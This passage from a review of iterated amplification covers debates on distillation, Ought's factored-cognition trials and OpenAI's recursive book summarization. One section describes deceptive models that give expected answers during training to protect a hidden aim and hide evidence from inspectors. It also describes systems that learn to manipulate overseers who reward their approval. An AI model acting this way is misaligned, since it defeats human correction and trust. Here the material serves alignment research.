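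Scientific work may not divide so easily. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists who think for a week each, one after another, could match a single scientist's year. The commenter he was arguing with thought they plausibly could, but doubted that ten million people with ten minutes each could match one scientist's week, unless they became "human transistors", like the clerks. The ten million would have about 10,000 times as much time in total, but ten minutes is too short to catch up on earlier work. A newcomer with a week can spend a day or two catching up and then add to it.

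Christiano replied that nobody needs to hold a whole theory in mind. If the theory is that the world satisfies conditions A and B, one person can keep track of A and another of B. He conceded that some skills may exist only as trained intuition in one person's brain that small questions cannot draw out. The team would then have to develop the skill from scratch, and he thought the main question was whether it could do so without the training that person had.

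Some people who use the comparison later argued only that a large team of non-experts could match an expert, which is a weaker claim and concerns ability. They treated the long-thinking person as an aid to intuition. Even if HCH were equivalent to a person who had thought for 10,000 years, we still wouldn't know what such a person would want.

### What the distilled model may come to want

According to the distillation premise, a model that learns a well-meaning team's answers will be well-meaning too. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) examines both whether people would be happy with a model that pursued its training objective (outer alignment) and whether training produces a model that pursues that objective (inner alignment).

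When X learns by imitation, its objective is to answer as the team would. With unlimited data, training time and model size, it would end up answering as HCH does, so outer alignment depends on whether HCH is safe. Hubinger hopes that people do all the thinking in HCH and that the designers can control what those people do. He acknowledges that the people might still carry out a misaligned policy, by accident or on purpose.

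Inner alignment would be uncertain even if HCH were perfect, because training evaluates a model's answers, and very different motives can lead to the same answer. A model may answer as the team would because that is its aim, or it may have a different aim and give the expected answers during training so that training doesn't change that aim. Hubinger calls the second kind of model deceptive.

He proposes that H inspect the current model for deception at regular intervals, with help from an earlier version of the model. The inspections have to catch deception as soon as it appears, because a deceptive model may start to hide the evidence. The inspecting team is always at least as strong as any team the model has learned to imitate. But the model could become stronger than those teams if it found a more compact way to do what they do, and Hubinger thinks it must find one for training to be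 competitive. Even an inspector stronger than the model could fail if deception is easier to hide than to find.

Hubinger therefore suggests checking for myopia, a simpler property that would rule deception out. A myopic model, in his sense, chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH's answer, and not by the answer's effects. A model that chooses answers for their effects might also give simpler and less useful ones because they make the person who consults it easier to predict.

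Christiano and colleagues expected that in many applications X would learn to maximise a reward based on the team's judgement rather than imitate the team. A commenter on Cotra's exposition considered imitation safe but reward maximisation unsafe, and asked for separate names for the two. Yudkowsky expected that a system much smarter than its overseers would manipulate them if it was rewarded for their approval in training. The assurance that an imitator adds nothing of its own does not apply to a system trained on reward.

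Small chances of failure could also add up. If each round independently had a 99.9% chance of preserving alignment, all of the first 1,000 rounds would succeed only about 37% of the time. This assumes that no round repairs the damage of an earlier one, while AlexMennen's Go analogy depends on such repairs. Ordinary errors might well be repairable, since H can notice and correct bad answers. But a deceptive model would give H good answers as long as doing so served its goals, so H would see nothing to correct.

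In later work, the hope is that distillation will not pass on motives, at least bad ones. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* suggests distilling a model that may be seriously misaligned, to keep its abilities but not its misalignment. It rates such techniques as mildly to moderately promising.

### Whether there is one property to preserve

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, had few objections to distillation. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (Armstrong, 2018) he argued instead that "preserve alignment" is not a valid concept, because systems are aligned only for certain tasks and at certain levels of power. A spam filter is aligned as long as it cannot influence which messages people send. Let Tₙ be the tasks that Xₙ attempts and Pₙ the set of policies it can choose from. Armstrong accepts that some process could probably guarantee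 the following:

If Xₙ is aligned on Tₙ using Pₙ, then Xₙ₊₁ is aligned on Tₙ using Pₙ.

But developers want Xₙ₊₁ to take on the larger tasks Tₙ₊₁ with the wider options Pₙ₊₁, and the guarantee covers neither. A model may have behaved well only because it lacked the power to behave badly.

Splitting up a task also hides facts that a copy needs to act well. Armstrong imagines a copy whose only task is to drive a virtuous person to an important meeting, and there is a pigeon in the road. The right choice depends on whether the bird is a common pigeon or the last male of its species, and on how much the meeting matters. H could give every copy the full context, but then the copies would no longer be working on small separate questions. H could instead specify every trade-off in advance, but that would mean doing most of the work of defining human values first.

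H can also be manipulated. At later stages H depends on copies to summarise information and predict results, and their wording can push H towards almost any decision, even if everything they say is true. A shared bias is enough to cause this, even if the copies don't coordinate. Suppose H asks several copies for a plan and stops them all as soon as one produces an appealing plan. Distillation will then favour whatever produces appealing plans fastest, and Armstrong expects that after a few more rounds the model will be extremely good at manipulating H.

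Wei Dai replied under Armstrong's post that Cotra's exposition omits corrigibility, the property through which Christiano hoped to achieve alignment. Roughly, Christiano calls a system corrigible if it tries to be helpful while keeping its user in control. A corrigible model does not need a complete account of human values, and it would let people correct its mistakes. Corrigibility may therefore be easier to learn than human values, and small errors in learning it may matter less. Dai added that this advantage might be illusory, and that the scheme requires H to be corrigible already, which a religious fanatic would not be. Armstrong remained doubtful because he had repeatedly failed to make strong forms of corrigibility work.

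Christiano later confirmed to Armstrong that, for the induction to work, "aligned" must also mean that a model judges its successor in a way that keeps the successor aligned and able to judge the next one. Armstrong agreed that a property defined this way passes from round to round, but he found it much less intuitive than ordinary niceness. He thought any such property would probably either be too narrow to make a system safe or already contain a full account of human values.

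Researchers also disagree about whether training can produce corrigibility. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Christiano compared such training to breeding animals for docility, which he thought much easier than breeding them to care about one complicated goal. Yudkowsky considers deference unnatural for a mind, like a superintelligence continuing to believe that 51 is prime, and expects deference to break down as intelligence grows. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* defends MIRI's strong confidence that the problem is hard, citing technical intuitions from the institute's own research.

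### Which premises are empirical

The first and third premises are mainly empirical, because researchers can test whether a model imitates a person closely and whether its faults grow or shrink over several rounds of distillation. An experiment on motives, however, also needs a way to detect a model that hides its motives. Armstrong's objection is conceptual, because no experiment can show that a property is preserved until someone has said what that property means for tasks the model has not yet been given.

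The amplification premise is partly conceptual and partly empirical. The conceptual question is whether an office full of clerks can be said to try to do anything and, if it can, whose understanding counts. The empirical question is how much hard thinking can be divided into steps that people understand, and Christiano thought his disagreement with Yudkowsky was largely about this. He proposed settling it with simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differed, and thought there was a good chance of convincing demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, a commenter on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* asked whether any had appeared, and thought none had. Christiano answered that progress was reasonable on easier problems of the same kind, but much slower than he had hoped.

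## Factored cognition at Ought, with people and then with language models

Ought, which had Christiano on its board, put factored cognition to the test, first with human participants and later with language models.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question about a field of physics they have never heard of, which is probably too little time to learn the field alone. They can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers come back at once. If each copy can delegate to 100 more, the two levels of helpers supply about 2,500 hours of work, more than a year of full-time employment. The hypothesis is that a large enough team of such helpers can match one person who works on a problem for as long as it takes, at least for most problems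 that matter.

Factored cognition is a hypothesis about thinking, while iterated amplification is a training method that depends on it. The hypothesis could be true and the method still unsafe, for example if distillation produced a deceptive model. A commenter on Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving math problems by relay* made the same distinction, saying that factored cognition concerns how capable the assembled system can become, not whether it stays aligned.

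Factored cognition is also stricter than ordinary division of labour. Different people design the battery and the steering of an electric car, but they all know they are building a car. In factored cognition, someone solving part of a physics problem need not have seen the whole problem or even know that it concerns physics. Ought wanted this restriction because it hoped to turn thinking into training data. When someone answers a question after a month's thought, most of what produced the answer is in their head, but when they have seen only one short page, a model can learn from that same page.

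In principle, people can carry out any computation by answering small questions. In 2018 Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, built a program called Affable that stores what people do at each step and repeats it when the same situation comes up. He used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computer program. After he worked through two tiny expressions, Affable could evaluate every other expression without human help. It remained uncertain whether people who each see only a fragment of a problem can come up with the right steps when nobody has already turned the problem into a program.

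### The first trials with people

In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour sessions online, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. Participants used a web app called Mosaic, which showed them one question at a time and let them answer it or ask subquestions for others to answer (Ought, *Progress update*, 2018). Most sessions used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and participants had up to 90 seconds for each piece of work.

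A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought was confident that the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. Overall, it judged that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and it suspected that the sessions had not yet reached the hard part. The time limit had also made people frantic. Ought came to prefer limiting how much they could read and write, for instance to 400 characters.

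From September to November 2018, Ought ran a looser test, based on an idea from Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the paper on iterated amplification. Programmers worked in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require mathematical insight and working code. Each player had ten minutes and then left their notes and code for a newcomer. Goldhaber and Evans report that 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. On one problem, a chain of 41 players made substantial progress but never found the one faulty line of code, which was hard to locate in ten minutes.

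One player recalled opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts and needing the whole turn to read it. Turns went better when someone had left a clear next step. For example, one problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

The low score of four out of 40 is weak evidence against factored cognition. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Ought counted 281 turns, or about 70 minutes per problem on average, so many chains may have run out of players. Participants could also read the full problem and everyone's notes, so the game tested short working time but not narrow context. Goldhaber, who ran the project, could not tell whether the choice of problems, the teams or the software was to blame, and thought little could be concluded about the larger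 question.

### Judging answers instead of producing them

In March 2019 Ought switched from what it called factored generation, in which participants split up a task to complete it, to factored evaluation, in which they split up the work of judging answers that somebody else has already produced. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that completing any interesting task by decomposition had required extremely large trees of questions. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Judgements can also serve as a reward for training, whereas a demonstration does not specify which imperfect imitations are better than others.

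The new experiments resembled debate. A judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters and so never saw the whole review. Of two experts who had read it, one answered honestly and the other tried to convince the judge of a plausible wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question started a new game in which another judge had to decide which expert's reply to believe. Nobody could misquote the review, so every chain of questions could end in a quotation that a judge could trust.

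These trees grew too large as well. One ran for over two months and used 22 participants on 195 assignments without reaching an answer. Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win, but many of their tactics worked only under the game's rules. Ought decided to have its staff devise strategies and to test them on much smaller trees.

Ought (2020) published the results that January in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built the best case for the claim, using quotations to support subclaims that in turn supported the main claim, and a second expert added quotations against each step. Each judge saw only one step, never the review, and estimated how likely the claim in that step was to be true given the evidence below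 it. If the judges rejected any step, the whole claim was rejected.

Ought analysed 49 such arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgements. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted.

| What judges saw | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
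| The claim with quotations for and against | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 91% | 42% | 69% |

The researchers had to choose how to combine several people's estimates for a step and how high the result must be for the step to pass. For each row, they picked these settings after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. Performance depended heavily on the settings. With a more ordinary-looking choice, which takes a fairly low estimate for each step and requires it to exceed 50%, accuracy for the arguments with subclaims falls to 59%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

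The judges disagreed widely about individual steps, and some of their mistakes came from the narrow context. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The reviewer called them "rich kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers, but scattered remarks showed that they were older. The expert arguing against the claim could not condense those remarks into one short quotation. True claims failed for a similar reason when a paragraph conveyed praise as a whole but no single sentence in it did. Other failures happened because the experts sometimes chose ambiguous claims or built poor arguments, not because the task was split.

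Ought concluded that judges with little context can tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, but that the method was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. It expected larger trees to help and wanted eventually to evaluate claims about whole collections of books. Ought could not tell from the data whether adding a layer of subclaims had improved anything, the effect factored cognition most needed. But failure at this scale would not have refuted the hypothesis, because the trees in iterated amplification are far larger than a few dozen people can fill in.

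### Language models in place of people

Ought always intended models to take over from its participants. In 2019 it trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to split questions such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools was founded last. The system looked up the parts on Google and combined the results, and got about 30% of the questions right. On estimation problems, the model had to learn steps such as dividing the volume of a frog by the volume of a cell to find how many cells a frog has. It matched the human steps 15% of the time. Ought considered this weak evidence that the approach might work.

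The research group EleutherAI tested factored cognition on GPT-3, GPT-2's larger successor. In the simplest task, the model evaluated nested arithmetic such as ((9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1). Given ten worked examples, it either answered at once or first wrote out each simplification, here reaching 25 − 1 before 24. Writing out the steps raised accuracy from 15% to 66% with one level of nesting, from 4% to 39% with two, and from 2% to 17% with three. Padding the direct version with spaces, so that the model processed as much text, did not help.

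Accuracy fell with depth partly because one wrong step makes the answer wrong. But if each level succeeded independently 66% of the time, three levels would succeed 29% of the time, and the actual figure was 17%. EleutherAI suspected that the individual steps had become too hard for the model, since long expressions are difficult to copy and simplify. Nearly half of the responses at three levels had formatting errors such as unbalanced brackets.

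In this task the model could see the whole expression while it worked, so the steps did not have the narrow context that factored cognition requires. A second task came closer to this. EleutherAI defined functions in terms of other functions, and GPT-3 used separate calls to list the values it needed and to combine them. Accuracy was 22% at the first depth and 0.9% at the third, compared with 3% and zero for direct answers. EleutherAI's published example prompt for the combining step contains mistakes, such as giving 4 × 8 as 35, which may have lowered these scores. On a set of multiple-choice word problems, GPT-3 scored 21–22% with or without worked solutions, and guessing would score 20%. The hard part of these problems was finding the right calculation, and the model got little help with that.

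In autumn 2022 Ought (2022) released tools for building such systems, as part of its effort to have people supervise a model's process and not only its results. The Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE) records every call to a language model and displays the calls as a tree. The accompanying *Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022) shows how to write programs that split up a task. The same program can send its questions to a model or to a person.

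One of the tutorial's programs implements amplification with GPT-3. Its example question is what effect creatine, a supplement popular with athletes, has on cognition. With one level of splitting, it makes seven calls:

1. **Call 1** receives the question and an instruction to split it into two to five subquestions that make sense on their own. The model asks what creatine is, what cognition is, how creatine affects cognition, what its benefits for cognition are, and what its side effects on cognition are.
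2. **Calls 2 to 6** each receive one subquestion, without the original question or the other four. They run at the same time. The call about how creatine affects cognition returns that the evidence is mixed, with some studies finding better memory and reaction time and others finding no significant effect.
3. **Call 7** receives all five subquestions and their answers as background, along with the original question, and writes the final answer.

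Without splitting the question, GPT-3 answered that creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other forms of dementia. After the seven calls, it answered that the effect is mixed and may vary between people. The second answer is more cautious, but splitting the question probably contributed little to that, because the third subquestion is the original question reworded slightly, and its answer is nearly the same as the final one. The program also never looks up a study, so any fact that GPT-3 got wrong would end up in the final answer.

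The program can also split the subquestions. If it splits every question into five parts, two levels of splitting take 37 calls to GPT-3 and three take 187. The program has no distillation step to curb this growth, so it must repeat the calls whenever the same question comes up again.

### Repairing a pipeline step by step

Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe how Ought's staff improved such programs for questions about scientific papers. A developer starts with a simple way of splitting the task and runs it on papers for which experts have written the correct answers. They then look through the calls in ICE to find the step that went wrong, improve it, and run the program again.

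The starting point in each case was the method Ought's product used at the time, in which a small model picked the most relevant paragraph and GPT-3 answered from it. The table gives accuracy on test questions the developers set aside.

| Question | Test items | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did this medical trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
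| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did the experiments compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did each group keep to its treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Assorted questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

For the first question, the researchers tried to copy their own way of reading a paper. The first branch of their program listed the groups in the trial, described each one, and asked whether any of them looked like a placebo group. The second branch asked, for every paragraph, whether there had been a placebo, and combined the answers. Almost all of the improvement came from the second branch. Whenever the first branch identified a likely placebo group, its later steps indicated that the participants might have known which group they were in, and its final answer was uncertain.

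A keyword search did nearly as well, with 94%, so the question with the highest score in the table hardly needed decomposition or even a language model. The search looked first for words such as "open-label", meaning that participants know what they are getting, and then for words such as "placebo". Keyword search got only 10% right when describing the placebo.

For questions about how well patients kept to their treatment, the original method mostly failed by missing information that was in the paper. In all 51 of these cases, it had selected the wrong paragraph. Selecting several paragraphs with a better method raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, and showing the model examples of good answers raised it to 70%. About half of the gain therefore came from the examples rather than from splitting up the task. For the language-processing papers, better selection added 17 points and examples added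 another 14.

Reppert and colleagues acknowledge that their splits helped mostly by letting the model use long texts more effectively. According to Stuhlmüller and colleagues, models of the time had room for about 7,000 characters, much less than a scientific paper. Models that can read the whole paper presumably need this kind of splitting less. Splitting has a different purpose in the transit example, where the person cannot judge the answer however much text the system can read.

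### Comparison with the five conditions

"Iterated" means something different here than in Christiano's iterated amplification. In each round of Ought's workflow, people improve the program and leave the model unchanged, while each round of Christiano's improves the model. *Iterated Decomposition* meets the second of the five conditions, since people design the split and decide how to combine the answers. It mostly meets the third, since it calls one model repeatedly for the parts and uses some smaller models to select text. It fails the first because the developers had an answer key and used it to decide what to fix. It also fails the last two. Reppert and colleagues list distillation as future work, mainly as a way to run complicated splits more efficiently.

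In the creatine program, GPT-3 writes even the subquestions, so a person influences how the question is split only through general instructions. Ought's trials with people relied on human judgement throughout, but people stood in for copies of a model, and nobody trained a model on the results. These projects therefore provide evidence about which tasks can be split and the drawbacks of splitting them. They can't show whether alignment survives a round of training, because they didn't include one.

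### Elicit and the end of the programme

After the film-review experiment, Ought stopped running trials of factored evaluation and started building a product called Elicit. Elicit first helped people make forecasts, and Ought later turned it into an assistant that finds scientific papers and answers questions about them. In *AMA Ought*, an online Q&A in August 2022, the staff explained how Elicit might decide whether a study was double-blind (neither patients nor researchers knew who received the treatment). The system would divide that question into smaller ones until a model only had to check whether a particular paragraph mentions a placebo.

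The staff argued that this approach was safer because developers would not train the parts together to maximise one final score. Each part could then be a small model whose job people could check, and people would understand the whole from how they had assembled it. One questioner worried that the parts might themselves be misaligned, and that a system built from them might become extremely good at something nobody had intended. The staff did not expect to eliminate the training of whole systems on final results, but thought reducing it would help.

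Elicit became an independent company in 2023 with $9 million in investment, and reported more than 200,000 users a month. Ought said it spun Elicit off because a separate company could raise money and expand, according to Data Phoenix's *Elicit becomes a public benefit corporation after raising 9m in seed funding*, and Ought kept a stake. The spin-off is the latest entry in Ought's *Updates*.

Ought ran no successor to its experiments with people. In a comment on Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Wei Dai later asked whether these had been the last ones, since they did not seem very conclusive, and what that implied for alignment methods that rely on factored cognition. Nobody replied. When someone at the 2022 question session asked who else was still researching factored cognition, one staff member wasn't sure. Another named Samuel Bowman at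 New York University and a researcher at OpenAI, and later added Jonathan Uesato at DeepMind. The second staff member also pointed to language-model research that split reasoning into steps without calling it factored cognition.

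## Recursive summarization of whole books

The closest documented descendant of iterated amplification is an OpenAI system for summarizing novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarize short passages of a book, then to summarize those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. They call this a specific instance of iterated amplification, except that a fixed rule splits the task and training starts with the smallest parts. Christiano co-wrote the paper, and he and Jan Leike managed the team.

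OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents the project as a test of ways to supervise models on work that people find difficult or slow to evaluate. Labellers, the people OpenAI paid to write and judge summaries, took over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than another hour to summarize it, over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks in the new method took. In the time needed for 100,000 small labels, they could have summarized at most 2,000 books. Unlike a transit plan, a novel is within human scale, so the researchers could still have people read some of the books and find out how well the method had worked.

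### The tree for one book

In its general form, the method has a model either decompose a task, by generating a simpler one to be answered, or respond to it, using any answers collected so far. For books, a short program does all the decomposing, so the model only has to learn to respond. If a text is short enough, the program has the model summarize it directly. Otherwise, the program cuts the text into chunks, preferably at chapter or paragraph breaks, and applies the same rule to each chunk.

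Each node of the resulting tree is one summary to write. Only the lowest nodes, called leaves, summarize the book's text directly. A node's height is the number of steps from it down to the leaves, which have height 0. Its depth is the number of steps up to the final summary, which has depth 0.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, put the average at 1.3 to 1.4 tokens per word, so a book of 100,000 words has about 135,000 tokens. Wu and colleagues gave each leaf about 600 tokens and generally aimed to shrink the text by a factor of 5 to 10 at each node. With typical lengths within their limits, the tree looks like this:

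| Height | What each node reads | Nodes | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A passage of the book | 225 | 600 | 100 |
| 1 | About 12 leaf summaries | 19 | 1,200 | 170 |
| 2 | 6 or 7 summaries from height 1 | 3 | 1,100 | 190 |
| 3 | 3 summaries from height 2 | 1 | 570 | 200 |

The model writes 248 summaries to produce a final one of about 150 words. The text shrinks sixfold at the leaves, sevenfold at height 1 and nearly sixfold at height 2, but only about threefold at the top, where little is left to condense.

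A passage from the middle of a novel is hard to understand on its own, so each node also received earlier summaries from its own depth, as many as fit. A leaf received nothing from later chapters, and GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens limited how many earlier summaries it could receive. After the passage and space for the answer, there was room for about a dozen, covering a little over 5,000 words of the book.

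### Training one node at a time

To collect a label, the researchers ran their best model over a book, picked a node, and gave a labeller that node's input text. The labeller either wrote a summary as a demonstration or chose the better of two summaries by the model. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations. They then used the comparisons to train a reward model, as in the backflip experiment, and used reinforcement learning to train the summarizer to score well with it, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained by imitation.

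At the leaves, labellers took about 6.5 minutes to write a demonstration, including reading time, and under two minutes per comparison when they compared three summaries of the same passage. In a test with a smaller model, 10,000 demonstrations plus 10,000 comparisons gave clearly better leaf summaries than 20,000 demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning treated each node as a separate task and rewarded each summary only for how well it summarized its own input text. If a leaf summary omitted a clue and the final summary made no sense as a result, the leaf's reward did not change.

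Training also changed the model's inputs. If labellers compare height-1 summaries built from the model's current leaf summaries, training on those comparisons changes how the model writes leaf summaries. Its height-1 nodes then receive inputs unlike any it has trained on. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift, a term from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. It gets worse later in the book and higher in the tree, because those nodes depend on more of the model's own writing. Christiano and colleagues had handled the same problem by having H contribute transcripts throughout training.

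Wu and colleagues instead trained from the bottom of the tree up. They began with the leaves at the start of each book, then added the height 1 node above them, and moved on to whole trees once the early summaries looked reasonable. They did not systematically measure how much the shift hurt, but found that more training at the leaves generally improved ratings at height 1.

### Results on forty new books

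GPT-3 had learned about many famous books in pretraining. When the researchers gave it a version of Harry Potter with many of the characters renamed, it still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. For the main test they therefore used the 40 most popular books published in 2020, according to Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's pretraining data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated each other's summaries and the models' from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time about which model summaries were better.

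Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human-written summary, and over 15% received a 5. On average, though, the model's summaries were far worse than the labellers'. Reinforcement learning clearly helped the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. One summary by the version trained only on demonstrations was mostly one repeated sentence about a boy who survives a plane crash.

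Models trained on just the first subtree, meaning the first height 1 node and the 10 to 13 leaves below it, did about as well on whole books as those trained on full trees. Labellers could therefore supervise a small part of the task and get a model that handled the rest, partly because the task is nearly the same at every node. Full-tree training, in which people judged summaries built on many layers of the model's own summaries, was the part of the experiment most like iterated amplification, and it brought no measurable benefit. The last full-tree version of the largest model was worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues list possible causes, including poor inputs and a poor mix of training tasks, but could not explain the drop or rule out a bug.

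OpenAI also used the summaries to answer questions from NarrativeQA, a standard test about books and film scripts. The results were competitive, though OpenAI amended its original claim after learning of better earlier work. GPT-3 did extremely well on the same questions without summaries, presumably because it remembered the stories, so the test is a poor measure of how well the system read.

### Where the summaries went wrong

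In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model summarized the passage without that context and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage.

A mistake like this becomes harder to catch further up the tree, because labellers judged each summary against the node's input, and only the leaves received text from the book. A labeller at height 1 would find a proposal in the input, rate a summary that repeated it as accurate, and might mark down one that left it out. At the top of the tree in the table, the labeller would compare the final summary with about 420 words that the model had written. Training above the leaves therefore rewarded agreement with the model's earlier summaries, whether or not those summaries matched the novel.

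Wu and colleagues would have preferred labellers to judge every summary against the part of the book it covered, using the lower-level summaries as an aid. But GPT-3's context window was too short for the model to consult the original text in the same way, and the change would have complicated the software and the labellers' work.

Other errors came from omissions. A leaf keeps what seems important in its own 600 tokens. In a mystery, a detail from an early chapter may turn out to matter only near the end, after the leaf has dropped it, and no later node rereads the text. A slow build-up of love or resentment can also be lost if each sign of it is too small for a chapter summary.

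In Christiano's scheme, H could learn who the murderer is and then ask what that character was carrying in chapter 3. In the book program, the only subtask is to summarize the next chunk. Wu and colleagues tried a simpler substitute for such questions, rerunning the tree with a NarrativeQA question added at every node to direct the summaries toward relevant details. By their count, the resulting text gave correct answers to 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for the ordinary summaries. This required a complete new tree for every question.

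Losses also add up from level to level, and labellers rated full-book summaries much lower than the summaries at individual nodes. The labellers reported that the model often confused characters and listed events without conveying what the story was about. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Moving the boundaries between chunks of text also noticeably changed the final summary.

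### Comparison with the five conditions

Wu and colleagues come closer to the 2018 proposal than Ought did with language models, because they trained a model on human judgements of work that it had helped to produce. Measured against the five conditions, their method does as follows:

1. **No outside reward or answer key:** met. Labellers' demonstrations and comparisons supplied the whole signal for fine-tuning.
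2. **Human judgement decides how to split and combine:** half met. People showed the model how to combine summaries and judged its attempts, but a program split every book without regard to what was in it.
3. **Copies of the current model answer the parts:** mostly met. One model came to write the summaries at every height, although some of the trees used in training came from older versions.
4. **The model trains to give the combined answer directly:** not met. The model learned to summarize a few pages or a few summaries, never to turn a whole book into a summary in one step.
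5. **The cycle repeats until the model exceeds unaided human ability:** not met. Training ran for many rounds, but people who had read the books still wrote better summaries.

The missing step in the fourth condition is distillation, which here would mean training a model on pairs of a full book and its final summary. Wu and colleagues mention this possibility, but it would have required a model with a very large context window. It would also have saved little computation, because most of the computation goes into reading the book at the leaves. Because the researchers skipped distillation, the experiment provides no evidence about whether it preserves alignment.

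Keeping the tree, however, makes oversight easier than it would be with a distilled model, because a reader who doubts a sentence in the final summary can trace it through the nodes to the original passage and find where any mistake began.

The lack of human judgement in the second condition matters more for the original idea. A fixed rule works for books because a summary of a long text can be built from summaries of its parts, but few tasks have this structure. For example, no program can specify in advance how to divide up the comparison of two transit plans. Wu and colleagues considered their general technique applicable to any task, but left open whether a model could learn to decompose hard real-world tasks. More general systems for long text, such as those in *Recursive Language Models* (2025), have a model call itself on parts of its input.

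### After context windows grew

GPT-3's context window held less than 2% of a 100,000-word book. By 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 had windows of about a million tokens, enough for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which is close to 600,000 tokens long. A model can now read a novel without a summarization tree, so the reason Wu and colleagues gave for not doing distillation no longer applies. But a larger window doesn't make the summary easier for a person to judge. Annotators for *FABLES* (2024), a study of book summaries, needed about 1.5 to 2.5 hours to check one list of claims against a book. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) cite figures of $200 to $250 and ten hours of work per book, not counting the time to read it.

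The tree remains in use under the name hierarchical merging. Ou and Lapata trace it to Wu and colleagues and note that later researchers ran it by prompting models without further training. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) uses it for books too long for a model's context window, alongside a simpler method in which the model updates one running summary after each chunk. *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025) summarizes the chunks of a novel and then the combined summaries, to help a system find relevant passages. These versions still decompose the task but do not use human feedback, which was OpenAI's reason for building the tree.

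AI agents now also use running summaries to help them remember long interactions. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a model to update such a summary, without collecting human preferences. A second model rewards each update based on how well it helps predict what the task will need later, such as the answers to questions about a scientific paper. This addresses a weakness in the 2021 training, where the model earned no extra reward for keeping a detail in a leaf summary if that detail mattered only later. The model still cannot go back to earlier text, so a detail the summary omits is lost unless the text mentions it again.

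Ou and Lapata tested whether merging summaries still helps when a model can read nearly the whole book at once. They used 194 novels averaging 133,000 tokens and a version of Llama 3.1 with a 128,000-token context window. On a measure of how well the facts in a summary match those in an expert's, merging scored 42, while a single reading of the book, cut off at the end of the window, scored 35. The merging score rose to 46 when each merging step also received key sentences from the original text, which is close to what Wu and colleagues had wanted to do. Ou and Lapata also checked summaries of one novel by hand. About 73% of the claims were correct with the added sentences, compared with 59% for ordinary merging and 60% for the single reading. One book is very little evidence, but the ranking is consistent with the concern that merging repeats and amplifies invented details.

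Even models with million-token context windows do not always produce a higher-rated summary when given a book's full text. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 25 classics, once from the full text and once from memory. The summaries from the text were usually judged more complete, but for *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo* the ones from memory were often rated higher. The same two models were the judges, and they were told to compare how much the summaries contained, not their accuracy, so a summary could win by including invented events. However, the researchers read samples for four of the books and generally agreed with the models' verdicts.

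*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse et al., 2026) compared human summaries with those of five leading models from spring 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The source texts included Chinese web novels, news, scientific talks and EU laws. Human raters preferred the human summary to any given model's 66% to 90% of the time, and model judges, which did not rate their own work, preferred it 70% to 95% of the time. The human summaries were more informative and more faithful to the source, while GPT and Claude scored higher on coherence. Incoherence had been one of the main faults of the book summaries in 2021. Stronger models have come out since, but fluent writing makes the remaining errors harder to notice.

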